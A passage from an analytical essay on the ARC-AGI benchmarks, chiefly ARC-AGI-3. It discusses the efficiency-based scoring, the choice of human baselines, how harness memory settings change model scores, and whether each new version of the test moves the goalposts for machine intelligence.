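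Competition entries have since caught up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored slightly higher in November, at 95.8%. But the winning entries run offline and their code is public, so other researchers can examine how much the makers built in.

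These scores mean less than they would have in 2019, because developers can now prepare for the test without seeing it. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The model will then be familiar with the kind of puzzle in the test, even though it hasn't seen the hidden ones. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes used in ARC puzzles, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice.

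### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 was the first test in the series to measure efficiency directly. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human player needed by the number the system took, and squares the result:

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Same number | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
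| Ten times as many | 1% |

Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the total is an average over all the games. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions because it thought half marks too generous for a system that needed twice as many actions as a person. The choice is reasonable but arbitrary, and it makes the score easy to misread, because a system that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score 25%.

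The score doesn't count thinking, so a model may reason for an hour before pressing a key. Chollet's formula also leaves out time, and a good argument for doing so here is that nothing in these games changes until the player acts. Acting is therefore the only way to get new information, which makes the number of actions a rough measure of experience in his sense. It is rough because a player who has worked out the route to the exit still has to use actions to walk there.

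A bigger difficulty is that the human players had little reason to use few actions. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on any one game. Anyone who wanted the $5 had reason to hurry, and pressing keys to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. A model has no such reason to hurry. People who earned a bonus for every action they saved would probably set a tougher baseline.

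ARC Prize first used the second-best of about ten players as the baseline, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could set an unreachable standard. It reported that scores rose by only about half a percentage point, but the effect can be much larger for a system near human level. If the second-best player needs 20 actions for a level and the median player needs 30, a system that takes 30 scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

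The median player is also better than the median person, because ARC Prize ranks only those who completed the level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. In its table for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Of the 14 people who tried one game, bp35, 12 failed to finish it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is far above an ordinary person's.

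The human standard also affects which games the test includes. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135, accepting only games that at least two people could finish. This rule excludes any game that people cannot finish, even if machines can finish it easily.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, ARC Prize tested four leading models on ARC-AGI-3, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous".

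OpenAI found that part of the explanation was the harness, the software that passes the test to a model, returns its answers and determines what the model can remember between steps. After every action, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures, fewer than the 50 actions a person needs to complete some levels.

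Researchers could easily run an experiment in which people play a game as a relay. Each player would make one move and leave the room. The next player would find a list of recent moves and a few remarks, work out what the game is about, make one move and leave too. The relay would probably do badly even if every player were brilliant.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The official 7.8% comes from a hidden set of games, so OpenAI did not triple that figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which also comes from the hidden games. The difference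 between the two sets is hard to correct for because ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder.

ARC Prize now publishes results with two kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results for different amounts of reasoning:

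| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must be for runs with the provider adapter, because a model that used so few actions with the standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7%. According to Faisal, by the end of the year GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

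More reasoning helps a great deal with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. One likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this in July.

### Is memory part of the ability?

Learning requires memory, so a test of learning that supplied it might seem to do part of the test-taker's work. Hendrycks and colleagues devoted three of their ten abilities to memory. With the standard harness, a model has to identify what will matter later and write it down, so poor notes reveal a real weakness. Using the same simple software throughout also makes it easier to compare different companies' models.

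On the other hand, none of the human players had to choose which thoughts to keep. A language model's weights stay fixed during a game, so a harness has to carry forward any information from earlier in the game. ARC Prize can choose between harnesses, but it can't measure a model's learning over a whole game without one.

In March ARC Prize argued that models should manage without special help, and that the way they received the games did not limit their performance. Its evidence was that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness built at Duke University, went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. ARC Prize concluded that engineers had in effect solved particular games and that their help didn't transfer. This may be true, but bp35 is a poor example because most people failed it too. OpenAI's result in July showed that a general memory setting could make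 a large difference without any advice about the games.

Chollet sets a better rule in his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder. He rules out any harness that is built for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. He admits that companies will then use different settings, and accepts this if they report the settings and the cost.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives a model a method for solving the games. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. Claude models with this harness scored 99% on the public games without any change to the models themselves, but the score partly reflects the method the engineers supplied. The engineers also reran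 any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, while human testers got one attempt.

By September, a model could work out its own method instead of getting it from a harness. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, in which case Chollet would give the developers some of the credit. Still, the games Astra played were hidden, and nobody had written a strategy for them into the harness.

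The score with preserved reasoning is the better measure of whether a machine can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, because people keep their thoughts between moves and the settings contain nothing about the games. The standard score measures the narrower skill of briefing a successor that remembers nothing else. That skill could matter in some kinds of work, but failing at it doesn't show that a model can't learn. Outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, however, so they can't check what the model carries from move to move.

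### Refining the measure or moving the goalposts

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time machines began to do well on the last one. It seems to admit this in its own paper, which calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

The defence of ARC's new versions is that the criterion has stayed the same. ARC Prize (2025) said that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. On this view, each version is only a sample of such tasks, and passing one was never meant to show that general intelligence had arrived. New versions are also needed for practical reasons, because old puzzles leak and developers practise on similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether the player can find out what the goal is, which earlier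 versions did not. Not every change has made the test harder for machines. The move to a median baseline made a score of 100% easier to reach, and it came months before any model reached that score.

The weakness of the criterion is that it guarantees a low score at first, however capable the machine is in general, because designers choose tasks that people can do and current AI can't. Someone could just as easily collect tasks that are easy for machines and impossible for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in a second. People would score close to zero, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A low score on a new ARC test shows that a gap exists, but it is little evidence of how large the gap is compared with everything the machine can do.

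ARC Prize has also loosened its standard for what counts as easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. They were probably not typical, since Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary people solved about 64% of the harder public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-3, people completed the public games in only 42% of their attempts. If a task counts as easy for humans when two people in ten can do it, machines have to outperform fairly talented people to close the gap with humans.

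The change from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was mostly a refinement, because it added exploration and a fair number of ordinary people can still solve most of the games. ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that it will test inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize will have kept to its criterion if a random visitor to the San Francisco testing centre can do the tasks in twenty minutes. But if the tasks need the kind of idea that most people never have, the test will be comparing AI with inventors rather than ordinary people.
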